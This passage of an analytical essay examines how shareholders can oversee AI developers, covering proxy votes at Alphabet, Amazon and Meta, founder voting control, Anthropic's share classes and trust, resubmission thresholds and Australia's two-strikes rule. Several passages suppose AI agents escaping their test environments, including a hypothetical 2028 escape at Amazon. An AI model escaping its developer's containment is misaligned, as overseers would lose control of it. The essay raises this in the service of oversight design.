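Companies can also influence what reaches the ballot. In 2025 Amazon notified the SEC that it planned to exclude twelve proposals on various subjects. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, proponents withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026, after the staff had stopped reviewing most of these requests, Amazon sought to exclude seven proposals, and none of them reached a vote. Alphabet filed one such notice in 2026 and Meta filed none, so Amazon may not be typical of the large developers.

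### What the proposals were about

Few if any of these votes dealt with severe or catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or AI agents escaping their developer's control. Of the 23 proposals in the FTI review, seven asked for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. There was one proposal each on the workforce, the board's oversight of risk, Alphabet's algorithms, a new board committee at Amazon and the duties of Alphabet's audit committee. The other eleven were about misinformation or human rights, a category that includes privacy and discriminatory advertising.

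Hong lists 13 subjects that AI-related proposals raised between 2022 and 2025, and catastrophic risk is not among them either. The closest are weapons development and the use of products for surveillance or in conflict zones. Most of the proposals were about social matters, including child safety, workers' rights and misinformation. Energy and water have become more prominent in the past two years because data centres have grown. A company could choose to discuss severe risks in a report on its ethical guidelines or board oversight, but the proponents were mainly asking about something else.

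Who filed the proposals helps to explain this. Most of those in 2023 and 2024 came from union funds, religious investors, pension funds and socially responsible investment firms, many of which had been pressing companies on labour or human rights long before AI became a concern. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, filed the proposals on training data. Cavé and colleagues name no filers that specialise in catastrophic AI risk.

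So the low percentages are weak evidence of how investors would vote on, for example, a request that Alphabet publish its dangerous-capability test results before it releases a model. Apparently nobody has put such a request to them. Proponents may also find it easier to make the case in 2027, because the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems came to light in July 2026, after Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had held their annual meetings in late May and early June.

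### How proxy advisers and asset managers decide

Most large investors receive research and recommendations from ISS, Glass Lewis or both before they vote. The two firms have supported AI proposals more often than the voting results suggest. Cavé and colleagues report that Glass Lewis recommended voting for 17 of the 20 that reached a ballot in 2023 and early 2024. They found ISS's recommendations for only seven, and ISS supported six of those.

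Both firms tend to support proposals for more disclosure about risks that could materially affect the company. They consider what the company already publishes, how that compares with its peers' disclosures, and whether the company has been involved in controversies. Both opposed the misinformation proposal at Microsoft because they thought the company already disclosed enough. Glass Lewis also opposed the proposal for a new Amazon board committee on AI and human rights, which investors could see as too prescriptive.

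Under that approach, a developer with a long safety framework and detailed reports on each model can argue, as Microsoft did successfully, that shareholders have the information they need. A proponent concerned with safety would then have to identify something specific that is missing, such as how often the company's agents have left their test environments. The amount a company discloses is a poor guide to how good its tests were, and a proxy adviser covering thousands of meetings is unlikely to check.

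Investors seem even more wary than the advisers of telling a board how to organise itself. Glass Lewis attributes the 3.7% vote at Alphabet partly to a reluctance to override directors without a clear problem to fix, and partly to concern that audit committees already have too much to do. Boards generally oppose AI proposals of every kind, and tend to say that their existing policies are sufficient and that more disclosure could reveal their strategy to competitors.

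The advisers' support did not decide these votes. No founder holds a majority of Amazon's votes, and Glass Lewis backed nearly all the AI proposals of 2023 and 2024, yet those that did moderately well at Amazon in 2024 still received less than 20% of the vote. The largest asset managers, such as BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, apply their own voting policies and are among the biggest shareholders of almost every large American company. Totals this low suggest that they mostly voted against the proposals, although a total doesn't show how any one manager voted.

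Some institutions have called for better oversight of AI outside shareholder votes. Legal & General Investment Management, a British asset manager, and Norges, which manages Norway's oil fund, have published what they expect of boards. Hong notes that a coalition of investors pressing for ethical AI represented more than $8.5 trillion in assets by February 2024. An investor with such expectations may still oppose a given proposal, perhaps because it considers the wording poor or prefers to raise the matter with the company privately. But publishing expectations commits an investor to much less than voting does, and the coalition's pressure has not produced a majority vote at any of these companies.

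### How founder control changes the count

Founder control is a share structure that gives founders more votes than their economic stake would. Alphabet and Meta do it with a class of stock that carries ten votes a share, while ordinary investors get one. Suppose the founders own a fraction *e* of a company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares. The founders' share of the votes is then

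10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*).

This exceeds one half when *e* is greater than 1/11, so founders with a little over 9% of the stock can outvote everyone else combined. At the time of the 2026 annual meetings, founders held 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, while owning less than 20% of each company's economic value.

These votes can be removed from the result to estimate outside support, the share of votes in favour among holders other than founders and insiders. If the founders voted all their shares against a proposal and every other shareholder voted, then

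outside support = reported support ÷ (1 − founders' share of the votes).

The proposal on training data won 10.2% of the votes at Meta in 2026. Other shareholders had 39.2% of the votes, so 10.2% is equivalent to about 26% of theirs. The next table applies the same calculation to other votes at the two companies that year.

| Company | Request (2026) | Reported support | Estimated outside support |
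| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Report on training data | 10.2% | 26% |
| Alphabet | Report on training data | 12.3% | 26% |
| Meta | Report on data centres and climate targets | 6.9% | 18% |
| Alphabet | Report on data centres and climate targets | 7.4% | 16% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 8% |
| Meta | One vote for every share | 26.5% | 68% |
| Alphabet | One vote for every share | 31.2% | 66% |

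These estimates are conservative because they assume full turnout. Many small investors never vote, which leaves the founders with a larger share of the votes cast. If Meta's other shareholders cast only 80% of their votes, about 30% of the votes they cast would have supported the training-data proposal, and the figure for Alphabet would be much the same.

The estimate also depends on which shares count as the founders'. In October 2026 the group of Chan Zuckerberg holding companies that approved Meta's new charter had about 56.1% of the votes, less than the 60.8% that Glass Lewis gives for the time of the annual meeting. The group may not hold every share the founders control. If the formula used 56.1%, outside support for the training-data proposal would be 23% instead of 26%.

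Calculating outside shareholders' support in earlier votes requires knowing the founders' voting power that year. But whenever founders hold more than half the votes and oppose a proposal, the share of other votes in favor is at least double the reported figure. So the Alphabet and Meta proposals that received 10% to 20% in 2024 had the support of at least 20% to 40% of the other votes.

Amazon provides a rough check on this method. The proposal on data centres and climate targets got 18.4% there, compared with about 7% at Alphabet and Meta. After the adjustment, support was 18% at Amazon, 16% at Alphabet and 18% at Meta. Investors seem to have had much the same opinion of the proposal at all three companies, and the founders' shares account for almost all of the difference in the headline figures.

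The AI proposals of 2026 would therefore have failed even without the founders' votes. About three-quarters of the other votes went against the most popular of them at Alphabet and Meta. Founder control did defeat the proposals for one vote per share, which about two-thirds of outside votes supported, and it would also defeat a safety proposal with that much support. If Meta's founders opposed a proposal and everyone else supported it, the reported result would be 39.2% in favor.

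Outsiders have to estimate these figures because companies normally publish only the total. One of the 2026 proposals at Meta asked the company to report its results by share class, which would make most of this arithmetic unnecessary. According to Glass Lewis, the proposal received nearly majority support, apparently not counting the founders' votes.

Proponents have begun to make the same calculation themselves. In June 2026 the Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian non-profit acting for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, asked the e-commerce company Shopify to commit to respecting human rights and following international standards in its use of AI. BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026) reports that Shopify's board called the proposal a "solution in search of a problem" and that 86.14% of the votes went against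 it. SHARE estimated that 26.70% of independent shareholders had supported it.

The 13.86% support is consistent with SHARE's estimate only if independent shareholders cast about 52% of all votes. Shopify's founder, Tobi Lütke, has 40% of the voting power through a special founder share approved in 2022, as well as other high-vote stock. Excluding only that 40% would put outside support at 23%, so SHARE must also have excluded other insiders or allowed for low turnout. SHARE had an interest in a high estimate, but its figure is plausible and very close to the estimates for the training-data proposals at Alphabet and Meta.

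### Anthropic's share classes

Founders at Alphabet and Meta lose their voting majority if they sell enough shares. Founders may also lose it if their company issues enough new voting stock. Anthropic has five classes of shares, and its founders avoid this problem by jointly controlling the single Class F share. That share's weight adjusts so that it always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the company's final prospectus.

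| Class | Holder | Votes on general matters | Other powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% in total, one vote a share | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven founders | 50.1% | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Becomes Class A if sold to an unrelated buyer |
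| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Suppose a shareholder asks Anthropic to commission an outside audit of its safety framework, and the founders direct the Class F share against the proposal. If every Class A share supports it, it loses by 50.1% to 49.9%. If only 80% of Class A shares vote, all in favour, the company would report about 44% support. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Class A investors cannot change the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote", as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes.

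In practice, outside investors have less than 49.9%, because the founders also own Class A stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, counting some stock options and other awards. Some of the largest investors have no vote on general matters. Bercea (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, for example, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the company's stock, all of it in Class N.

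Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore cannot control Anthropic by himself, but any four founders can decide a general vote. If the founders do not reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided there is a quorum, so public shareholders could decide the result. Seven founders cannot tie unless someone abstains, but a tie would become more likely if one of them left.

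If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further period of 450 days begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A holders would then decide general matters, but they could not replace all the directors they elect in a single year's election. As The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains, the board would at that point divide into three groups elected in different years, the same kind of arrangement that Tesla's shareholders voted to end.

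### What the trust can do, and who can overrule it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to keep Anthropic to its public purpose. It has five seats, and trustees may not own Anthropic stock. Neil Shah, who works in global health, chairs it, and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, is a member. The trust can elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. The trust does not run the company and cannot directly dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit points out.

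This makes the trust more important than the shareholders' meeting for many safety questions. An investor who wanted Anthropic to commission an outside audit might do better to persuade the trustees, who could raise it with the directors they choose. But the trustees are not required to listen, and investors cannot vote on who the trustees are.

The founders also have some power over the trust. Jesse Fried, a Harvard University law professor who has studied the company's structure, told DT Next's *Corporate experiment* that a founder-controlled board committee can help overrule one of the trust's four board appointments. Four directors are a majority only on a board of seven or fewer. On a board of six or seven, losing one of them would leave the trust without a majority it chose. Fried considers the trust's authority "watered down" by changes made before the listing, but does not think the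 changes fundamentally alter how Anthropic is governed.

The newsletter thezvi concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees' power here presumably comes from their Class E shares, which vote only on special matters. Employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, and the class disappears when the founders' Class F share does. Staff who have given up part of their wealth may care more about the company's purpose than a typical investor does, but they also work for the founders. The trust would be in a weak position if it strongly disagreed with both groups, which could well happen over whether to release a model.

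### The case for insulating founders, and investors' objections

Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’ to promote public*. The reasoning is that safety can be expensive. A company that holds back a model for three more months of tests loses sales to competitors, and its share price may fall. If outside investors had a majority, they could replace some directors or support others who promised to move faster. Anthropic tells investors that it may delay or give up opportunities for its public purpose, and founders with 50.1% of the vote can do so without fear that impatient investors will remove them.

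However, the trust already protects most of the board from investors, who do not elect those directors. The argument from market pressure therefore supports the trust at least as well as it supports the founders' Class F share. That share adds the power to fill the remaining seats and defeat shareholder proposals. It protects the founders' judgement as well as the mission, and protecting their judgement is a benefit only if it is good.

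Investors object mainly to the lack of accountability. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, has long criticised arrangements that give founders more control than their financial stake would. Its executive director, Glenn Davis, told DT Next that the founders are ultimately "accountable to themselves", but the council will wait to see how Anthropic's arrangement works. Meta is the usual cautionary example. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after resisting shareholder proposals on the subject for years.

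People who care mainly about safety also have reason to worry, because insulation from the market protects the founders whether they decide to slow down or to hurry. thezvi finds that the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and that Anthropic does not intend to slow the pace of development on its own. Companies write prospectuses to sell shares and limit legal liability, so the tone of this one is weak evidence of what the founders would do in a crisis, but it contains little that outsiders could hold them to.

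The disagreement is partly about what investors would do with more power. Founder control removes a useful check if investors would demand more caution, but it guards against a danger if they would demand faster releases. At Alphabet and Meta, a large majority of outside votes opposed even modest requests for information about AI, though these votes don't settle the question because they were not about severe risks. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, and few of them asked about the company's governance. Anthropic's founders would be more accountable if public shareholders had a majority of the votes, but this evidence doesn't clearly show that they would also be more careful.

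### SpaceX and OpenAI

Voting power at SpaceX is concentrated in one person, Elon Musk, and the company has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, which chooses a majority of Anthropic's directors. The Council of Institutional Investors wrote a letter this year expressing concern about his control. If Musk wants to take a risk, he does not need to persuade any other shareholder, whereas an Anthropic founder has to persuade at least three of the other founders before they can use the Class F share.

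OpenAI has no public shareholders. Under the restructuring it completed in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board. Investors such as Microsoft own much of the stock but do not choose the directors. If OpenAI lists its shares in 2027 and keeps this arrangement, buyers will be in a similar position to Anthropic's Class A investors on who sits on the board, the question that matters most for safety.

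## Voting again: how repeated votes add pressure

A first vote on a safety practice shows directors how many shareholders object to it. A repeat vote also shows what shareholders think of the company's response. Suppose 30% of votes at Amazon support a request for a report on how it tests its AI models, and Amazon publishes one. If a request for a fuller report gets 10% the next year, the first report probably satisfied most objectors. If it gets 45%, the first report was probably inadequate, or it disclosed something that worried more people.

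Directors also know that the second vote is coming, which gives them a reason to act before it. But a change in support is not always a judgement on the company. The proponents may have reworded the request, unhappy investors may have sold their shares, or others may have tired of the subject.

### Resubmitting a proposal under Rule 14a-8

A proponent who loses can file the same proposal again if it did well enough the last time. Under the current test, which the SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020) explains, a company looks back over five calendar years for votes on substantially the same subject. It may exclude the new proposal if the latest of those votes took place within the past three years and support fell below a threshold. The SEC (2019) proposed these thresholds and adopted them the following year:

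- 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once
- 15% if they have voted on it twice
- 25% if they have voted on it three or more times

The old thresholds, which dated from 1954, were 3%, 6% and 10%.

The table follows a hypothetical shareholder request that Amazon publish its dangerous-capability test results before releasing a model. It assumes that the SEC does not carry out its plan to abolish Rule 14a-8.

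| Annual meeting | Support | Support needed to return | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 8% | 5% | Can return in 2028 |
| 2028 | 17% | 15% | Can return in 2029 |
| 2029 | 22% | 25% | Amazon may exclude it in 2030, 2031 and 2032 |
| 2033 | 28% | 15% | Can return in 2034 |

Support rises at every vote, yet the proposal is still off the ballot for three years. After the 2033 vote, the threshold returns to 15% because only two votes fall within the five-year period.

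To justify the higher thresholds, SEC staff examined proposals that won a majority on a second or later attempt between 2011 and 2018. Of these, 98% had received more than 5% of the vote on their first attempt. Among those that won on a third or later attempt, about 95% had received more than 15% on their second, and all had received more than 25% on their third or a later one. The last figure is true almost by definition, since a majority is more than 25%.

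The 98% figure suggests that a 5% threshold would have stopped very few eventual winners. A proponent who gets 8% cannot use it to estimate the chance of winning later, because the staff's sample left out every proposal that never won. If 1,000 proposals started above 5%, the figure could be 98% whether 50 or 500 of them went on to win.

The commissioners adopted the thresholds by three votes to two. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Divided SEC increases Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposal requirements* reports that the dissenters feared the changes would disenfranchise small shareholders. The SEC dropped a further test that would have let companies exclude a proposal with between 25% and 50% support on its third or later vote if support had fallen by a tenth or more since the previous one. Under that test, such a fall would have counted as a loss of interest even if the company had satisfied some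 supporters by doing part of what they asked.

Some AI proposals are already close to exclusion. In 2026 the training-data request got less than 15% of the vote at both Meta and Alphabet. If shareholders voted on the subject only in 2025 and 2026, both companies may exclude it until 2030. At Amazon, the request about data centres and climate targets got more than 15%, so on the same assumption it can return in 2027, but it would then need 25% in that vote to return again.

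The thresholds are based on reported support and don't adjust for founder control. The next table shows what share of the other votes a proposal needs if everyone votes and the founders vote against it. The Anthropic figure counts all Class A votes as outside votes, although the founders hold some of them.

| Company | Founders' share of votes | To reach 5% | To reach 15% | To reach 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
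| Meta | 60.8% | 13% | 38% | 64% |
| Alphabet | 52.9% | 11% | 32% | 53% |
| Anthropic | 50.1% | 10% | 30% | 50% |

At Meta and Alphabet, a proposal that a narrow majority of other shareholders supported every year could therefore fall short after its third vote.

### Child-safety proposals at Meta

Investors have put child safety to a vote at Meta repeatedly since at least 2021. In 2023 they asked for an annual report on how well the company's child-safety practices worked, as the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Meta Shareholders to Vote on Child Safety Impacts Proposal* (2023) describes. The 2024 request, reproduced in PRI's *Child Safety Online at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, was more specific, asking the board to set targets and publish figures showing whether harm to children had fallen.

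None of these proposals passed, and the 2024 one received 18.46% of all votes. But the *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), by Proxy Impact, the firm behind the most recent proposal, calculates that child-safety proposals won 56% of the votes outside management's control in 2021, 57% in 2022, 54% in 2023 and 59% in 2024.

Proxy Impact, which had an interest in a high estimate, put outside support in 2024 at 59%. The figure would be about 47% if every shareholder voted and the founders had the same voting power as in 2026. But 59% is consistent with the official result if outside shareholders cast only about 70% of their votes, which is plausible.

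The 18.46% was also below the 25% that a proposal needs to be resubmitted after three or more votes. So Meta might have had grounds to exclude another child-safety proposal the next year, even though most outside votes had probably supported the last one. Investors still filed a similar request for the 2025 meeting.

In 2026 they instead asked the board's compensation committee to study whether it could link senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety. Proxy Impact filed the proposal for one investor, and 13 faith-based and institutional investors co-filed it, according to Proxy Impact's *Shareholders Move to Link Meta Executive Pay to Child Safety* (2026). Their case looked stronger than before because juries in New Mexico and California had found against Meta in March. But the proposal received just 3.4% of the vote, according to CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results*, or about 9% to 11%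 of outside votes depending on turnout.

It is unlikely that most of the earlier supporters had become satisfied with Meta's record two months after those verdicts. The change of subject to executive pay probably explains much of the fall, since investors tend to be wary of telling a board how to do its job. Support for social proposals had also been declining generally. A second vote on the 2024 wording would have better shown what shareholders thought of Meta's response.

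Meta's board opposed the 2026 proposal, saying that the company already prioritised young people's safety and that its pay programme gave executives enough incentive to act on company priorities. It also said that the compensation committee was best placed to design the programme and that the report would add no benefit. Proxy Impact answered that the programme had no measurable condition on child safety. Progress on "societal issues" was one of four priorities for the 2025 bonuses, but the company said it had based the bonuses on revenue, user growth, wearable products and AI.

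On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by nearly every US state, as Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026) report. LB.ua's *Meta врегулювала позови штатів щодо шкоди дітям на 18 млрд* (2026) explains that Meta will pay 70% over ten years and owes the rest only if YouTube and TikTok also agree to pay the states and make similar changes to their apps. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

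The main settlement still needed court approval when the states announced it. It limits teenagers to two hours a day by default and blocks overnight use unless a parent lifts the restriction. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must also take on an independent auditor, who will report regularly and can raise concerns with the states. This requirement goes further than the annual report shareholders requested in 2023, and a court could enforce it.

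There is no good evidence that the shareholder votes caused the settlement. The states had sued in 2023, and Meta settled eight days into the trial, when it had already lost two other child-safety cases and four states were seeking up to $1.4 trillion. That legal pressure is enough to explain the settlement. The votes seem to have achieved little by themselves, since Proxy Impact wrote in May 2026 that Meta had still not published the figures and targets that shareholders had been requesting since 2020.

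### Australia's two-strikes rule

Losing a series of votes under Rule 14a-8 does not put any director's seat at risk. Australia attaches that threat to its annual vote on the remuneration report, in which a listed company sets out what it pays its directors and senior executives. Since July 2011 the process has worked as follows:

1. If at least 25% of eligible votes oppose the report, the company receives a first strike. Its next report must explain what it has done about shareholders' concerns.
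2. If at least 25% oppose the next report too, the company receives a second strike. Shareholders then vote at the same meeting on whether directors must stand for re-election.
3. If a majority says yes, the company has 90 days to hold another meeting, at which every director except the chief executive stands for re-election.

People whose pay the report covers cannot vote on it, so executives with large shareholdings cannot outvote the objectors in the first two steps. After a second strike, the count resets to zero, as Georgeson's *Exploring second strikes, equity grant votes, board spill resolutions* notes.

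Australia had held nonbinding votes on pay since 2005, but companies had largely ignored them. *Lower Defeat Thresholds for Minority Shareholders and Corporate Governance* tests the effect of the two-strikes rule using 13,432 company-years between 2006 and 2014. It compares companies where between 25% and 50% of votes opposed the report with companies that faced less opposition, before and after the rule began in 2011. Votes of this size led to a significant fall in the chief executive's excess pay (pay above what the company's characteristics would predict) after the rule began, but had no such effect before it.

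The comparison with earlier years makes it less likely that unusually high pay was just returning to normal. The study describes its evidence as suggestive, because companies do not receive strikes at random and some other difference between companies could explain the result. It found 369 strikes from 2011 to 2014. In about 69% of them, fewer than half the votes opposed the report, so a rule that required a majority would have missed most of these protests.

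Borthwick, Jun and Ma (2020), in *Changing board behaviour*, studied 2,074 company-years from 2005 to 2015 and likewise found that strong opposition restrained chief executives' pay more under the new rule than under the old one. Grosse, Kean and Scott (2015) matched 237 strikes in 2011 and 2012 with companies of similar size in the same industry without one. Chief executives' bonuses fell by 57.1% more at the companies with strikes, and their next remuneration reports were about three-quarters of a page longer.

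These studies differ on why shareholders vote against the reports. The two larger ones found more opposition where chief executives' pay was higher, or higher than expected. Grosse and colleagues found no link with either measure. They found that strikes were associated with companies' debt levels and market valuations, so some shareholders may have used the pay vote to complain about something other than pay. Their evidence covers only two years, and about 70% of the companies with strikes were making losses, so it may not apply to large, profitable companies. Still, shareholders could use a safety vote in the same way, to protest about a falling share price.

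Directors seldom lose their seats at the extra meeting. Guerdon Associates' *Two strikes rule on remuneration report voting* counts 40 companies with two strikes by 2013, of which only six held the meeting, and no sitting director lost a seat at one. The threat seems to work earlier and less directly. *Lower Defeat Thresholds* found that independent directors, especially those on the remuneration committee, became more likely to leave after a strike, and that directors lost seats on other companies' boards.

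A controlling shareholder can make the last step meaningless. Globe International received a second strike in 2012, and its shareholders voted to put the directors up for re-election. But the chief executive and his brothers, who owned 69% of the shares, were barred only from voting on the pay report and could still vote in the election. The chief executive and the chairman said publicly that they would use those votes to re-elect the directors.

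Critics also think the rule gives a minority of shareholders too much power and could be expensive if a company had to replace its board. In UQ Business School's *True cost of the two strikes rule*, Professor Walker suggests that a less dramatic mechanism might have worked just as well.

### Disclosure duties and votes against directors

Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, when at least 20% of votes go against the board's recommendation on any resolution, the company should say how it will find out why. It should publish an update within six months and later report what shareholders said and what it did in response. The Code doesn't threaten anyone's seat over such a vote, and a company can depart from it if it gives its reasons.

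The Code does not apply to the main American developers, but they could adopt its timetable voluntarily. If Meta had done so in 2026, three of the ten shareholder proposals on its ballot would have reached the 20% trigger. These were the proposals for one vote per share, annual votes on executive pay and voting results broken down by share class, and none of them was about AI.

Proxy advisers can add to the pressure on a board that responds weakly to a vote. ISS's US policy has generally been to oppose directors who fail to act on a shareholder proposal that won a majority of the votes cast the year before. It recommended voting against Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, after a proposal of that kind. Glass Lewis has used a trigger of 20% opposition for management's own resolutions, such as the vote on executive pay. A safety proposal with 15% support would not trigger ISS's policy, even at a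 company whose founders hold most of the votes.

Shareholders can also campaign against particular directors. In many American board elections the candidates run unopposed, and shareholders who dislike one can only withhold their votes. Under Delaware's default rule, a single vote in favour is enough to elect an unopposed candidate, although many large companies now require a majority. Withheld votes can still have an effect if there are many of them. At Disney in 2004, shareholders withheld about 43% of their votes from Michael Eisner, the chairman and chief executive. The board replaced him as chairman the same day but kept him as chief executive.

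Campaigners can urge shareholders to vote a certain way without collecting their proxies. Proxy Impact did this at Meta with an exempt solicitation, a public letter that argues for a particular vote but leaves shareholders to use the company's own proxy card. Campaigners could write a similar letter against the director who chairs a developer's safety committee. Rule 14a-8's resubmission thresholds would not apply, because the election is already on the ballot.

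Founder control hides protests against directors too. John Elkann, the least popular candidate at Meta in 2026, received 82.7% of the vote. If the founders supported him and everyone voted, about 44% of the other votes went against him. The result does not show why those votes were cast against him, so it is not evidence of a protest about safety.

### An illustration: voting twice on a safety report

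Companies have held recurring votes on subjects other than pay. Shell put its energy transition strategy to an advisory vote in 2021 and again in 2024. At Meta, a shareholder proposal listed in PRI's *Report and advisory vote on minimum age for social media at Meta* asked for a report and an advisory vote on a child-safety question.

The following hypothetical design applies the same idea to AI safety. It uses Amazon as the example because no founder there has a majority of the votes, and it uses Australia's 25% threshold.

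| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| April 2028 | Amazon publishes a safety report covering its tests, any departures from its safety framework and any incidents |
| May 2028 | Shareholders vote on the report, and 31% of the votes oppose it |
| August 2028 | The board publishes the objectors' reasons and promises an outside audit of how it isolates AI agents during tests |
| April 2029 | The next safety report includes the audit and lists what Amazon has changed |
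| May 2029 | Shareholders vote on whether the response was adequate, and 28% say it was not |
| August 2029 | The directors on the committee responsible for safety have offered to resign, and the board has accepted or published its reasons for refusing |

The second vote is only on the response. Shareholders satisfied with the audit but unhappy about the share price would have less reason to vote against it, though some still might. If opposition in May 2029 had been 12%, the process would have ended there.

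Directors would have to promise to offer their resignations if the second vote went badly. The rest of the board would decide whether to accept them, which should make the arrangement easier to reconcile with Delaware law than a binding vote on safety policy. Shareholders could request it in a nonbinding proposal.

The design would fail at Meta if the company counted every vote equally. Opposition from 31% of outside votes would be about 12% of the total, too little to reach the trigger. Excluding founders, directors and executives from the count, much as Australia does in votes on pay, would solve that problem. But the founders could still re-elect a director who had resigned, as at Globe International. The second vote would then mainly make public what outside investors thought of the response.

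At Anthropic, the vote could have a consequence that does not depend on the founders, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Anthropic could promise to send the trustees the result and the objectors' reasons, and ask them to reply publicly before they next choose directors. The trustees could still keep the same directors, but they would have to explain why.

Voter fatigue is a more general risk. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together put more than 175 shareholder proposals to a vote in five years, according to Glass Lewis. That is about 12 per company each year, and each one takes some of investors' attention. *Lower Defeat Thresholds* cites theoretical work suggesting that shareholders tend not to oppose management unless their votes are likely to affect the outcome. If so, fatigue should be worst at companies where the founders always win the vote.

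The evidence that people stop objecting is mixed. Support for the training-data proposals barely changed between 2025 and 2026. In Australia, strikes fell from 115 in 2012 to 70 in 2014, but opposition later rose again at large companies. Reuters reporter Kaye writes that 40 of the 300 biggest companies received a strike in 2024, just below the record of 41 the year before. Second strikes rose from two to 12. Holding a second safety vote only when opposition to the first reaches 25% would avoid asking investors about responses that few of them wanted.

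The speed of model releases is a harder problem for annual votes. Suppose one of Amazon's agents escaped from a test in July 2028, after that year's meeting. Shareholders could not vote on the next safety report until May 2029. They could not judge the company's response to that vote until May 2030, 22 months after the escape. Amazon might have replaced the model several times by then.

The board could shorten the delay by calling a special meeting, but even the 90 days allowed for an election at an Australian company could be longer than the time between two model releases. Annual votes are therefore better suited to judging practices that outlast a single model, such as how the company isolates its agents, whether it reports incidents promptly and whether it follows its own safety framework.

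## Whether boards change course after nonbinding votes

A board may act on a nonbinding vote because it has learned from the result, or because it fears what shareholders will do next if it refuses. Economists have studied both possibilities, mostly using votes on takeover defences, board elections and pay. The evidence on AI is limited to a handful of cases.

### Why a vote can tell the board nothing

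Levit and Malenko (2011), in *Nonbinding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, model a vote in which each shareholder has a little private information about whether a proposal would raise the company's value. The manager sees the tally and decides whether to adopt the proposal. He also cares about the company's value, but he has his own reason to dislike the proposal, so he needs stronger evidence than the shareholders do to favor it.

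Suppose a company with three equal shareholders holds a vote on an outside audit of how it isolates its AI agents. The audit is equally likely to be worthwhile or a waste, and the company would gain as much in the first case as it would lose in the second. Each shareholder has investigated separately and has a two-in-three chance of being right. The shareholders want the audit if it is more likely than not to be worthwhile. The manager expects it to embarrass him, so he wants it only if that chance is at least 85%.

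If everyone votes honestly, each vote in favour doubles the odds that the audit is worthwhile, and each vote against halves them.

| Votes for | Votes against | Chance the audit is worthwhile | Do shareholders want it? | Does the manager? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 89% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | Yes | No |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | No | No |
| 0 | 3 | 11% | No | No |

But a shareholder with doubts has a reason not to vote honestly. The manager acts only on a unanimous vote, so her vote matters only if both of the others are in favour. In that case their two opinions outweigh hers and the chance is 67%, which is enough for her to want the audit, so she votes for it despite her doubts. The others reason the same way, so every vote ends 3–0 and the manager learns nothing. He still puts the chance at 50% and refuses the audit.

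Doubters could vote for the audit only some of the time, so that the tally would still carry a little information. But they would be content to do this only if they voted for it about a third of the time. A unanimous vote would then put the chance at 74%, and the manager would still refuse.

A binding majority vote avoids the problem. A doubter's vote would decide the outcome only if the other two shareholders voted opposite ways. In that case their opinions cancel out, so she does best to follow her own. The company would make the right decision in 20 cases out of 27, compared with half the time if the manager always refuses.

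An activist investor may be able to restore honest voting by threatening a proxy fight, in which shareholders choose between the current directors and rival candidates. Levit and Malenko find that this works only if the activist's interests differ substantially from those of other shareholders. The example suggests one reason. A proxy fight is expensive, so an activist who cares only about the share price might want an 80% chance that the audit is worthwhile before starting one. That again takes a unanimous vote, so doubters would again hide their doubts. An activist with something extra to gain, perhaps a stake in a firm that sells such audits, might start one at 60%. A manager who wants to keep his job would then agree to the audit after a 2–1 vote, and shareholders could vote honestly.

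In a summary of *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals* (2010), Levit and Malenko write that a nonbinding vote can sometimes convey shareholders' views better than a binding one. A binding vote has a fixed threshold, while the support needed to persuade a threatened manager to act can vary with the company and the proposal.

The model predicts actual tallies poorly. Most AI proposals at the large developers have received less than 20% of the vote, far from unanimity. Big funds tend to follow published voting policies instead of working out when their votes would be decisive, and investors disagree about both the facts and what companies should do. But the model explains why directors may learn little from a vote that nobody can enforce. An activist cannot win a proxy fight against the founder at Meta, and although an activist could win one at Amazon, a fund would have to care enough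 about the isolation of AI agents to pay for the fight.

### How often boards act on a majority vote

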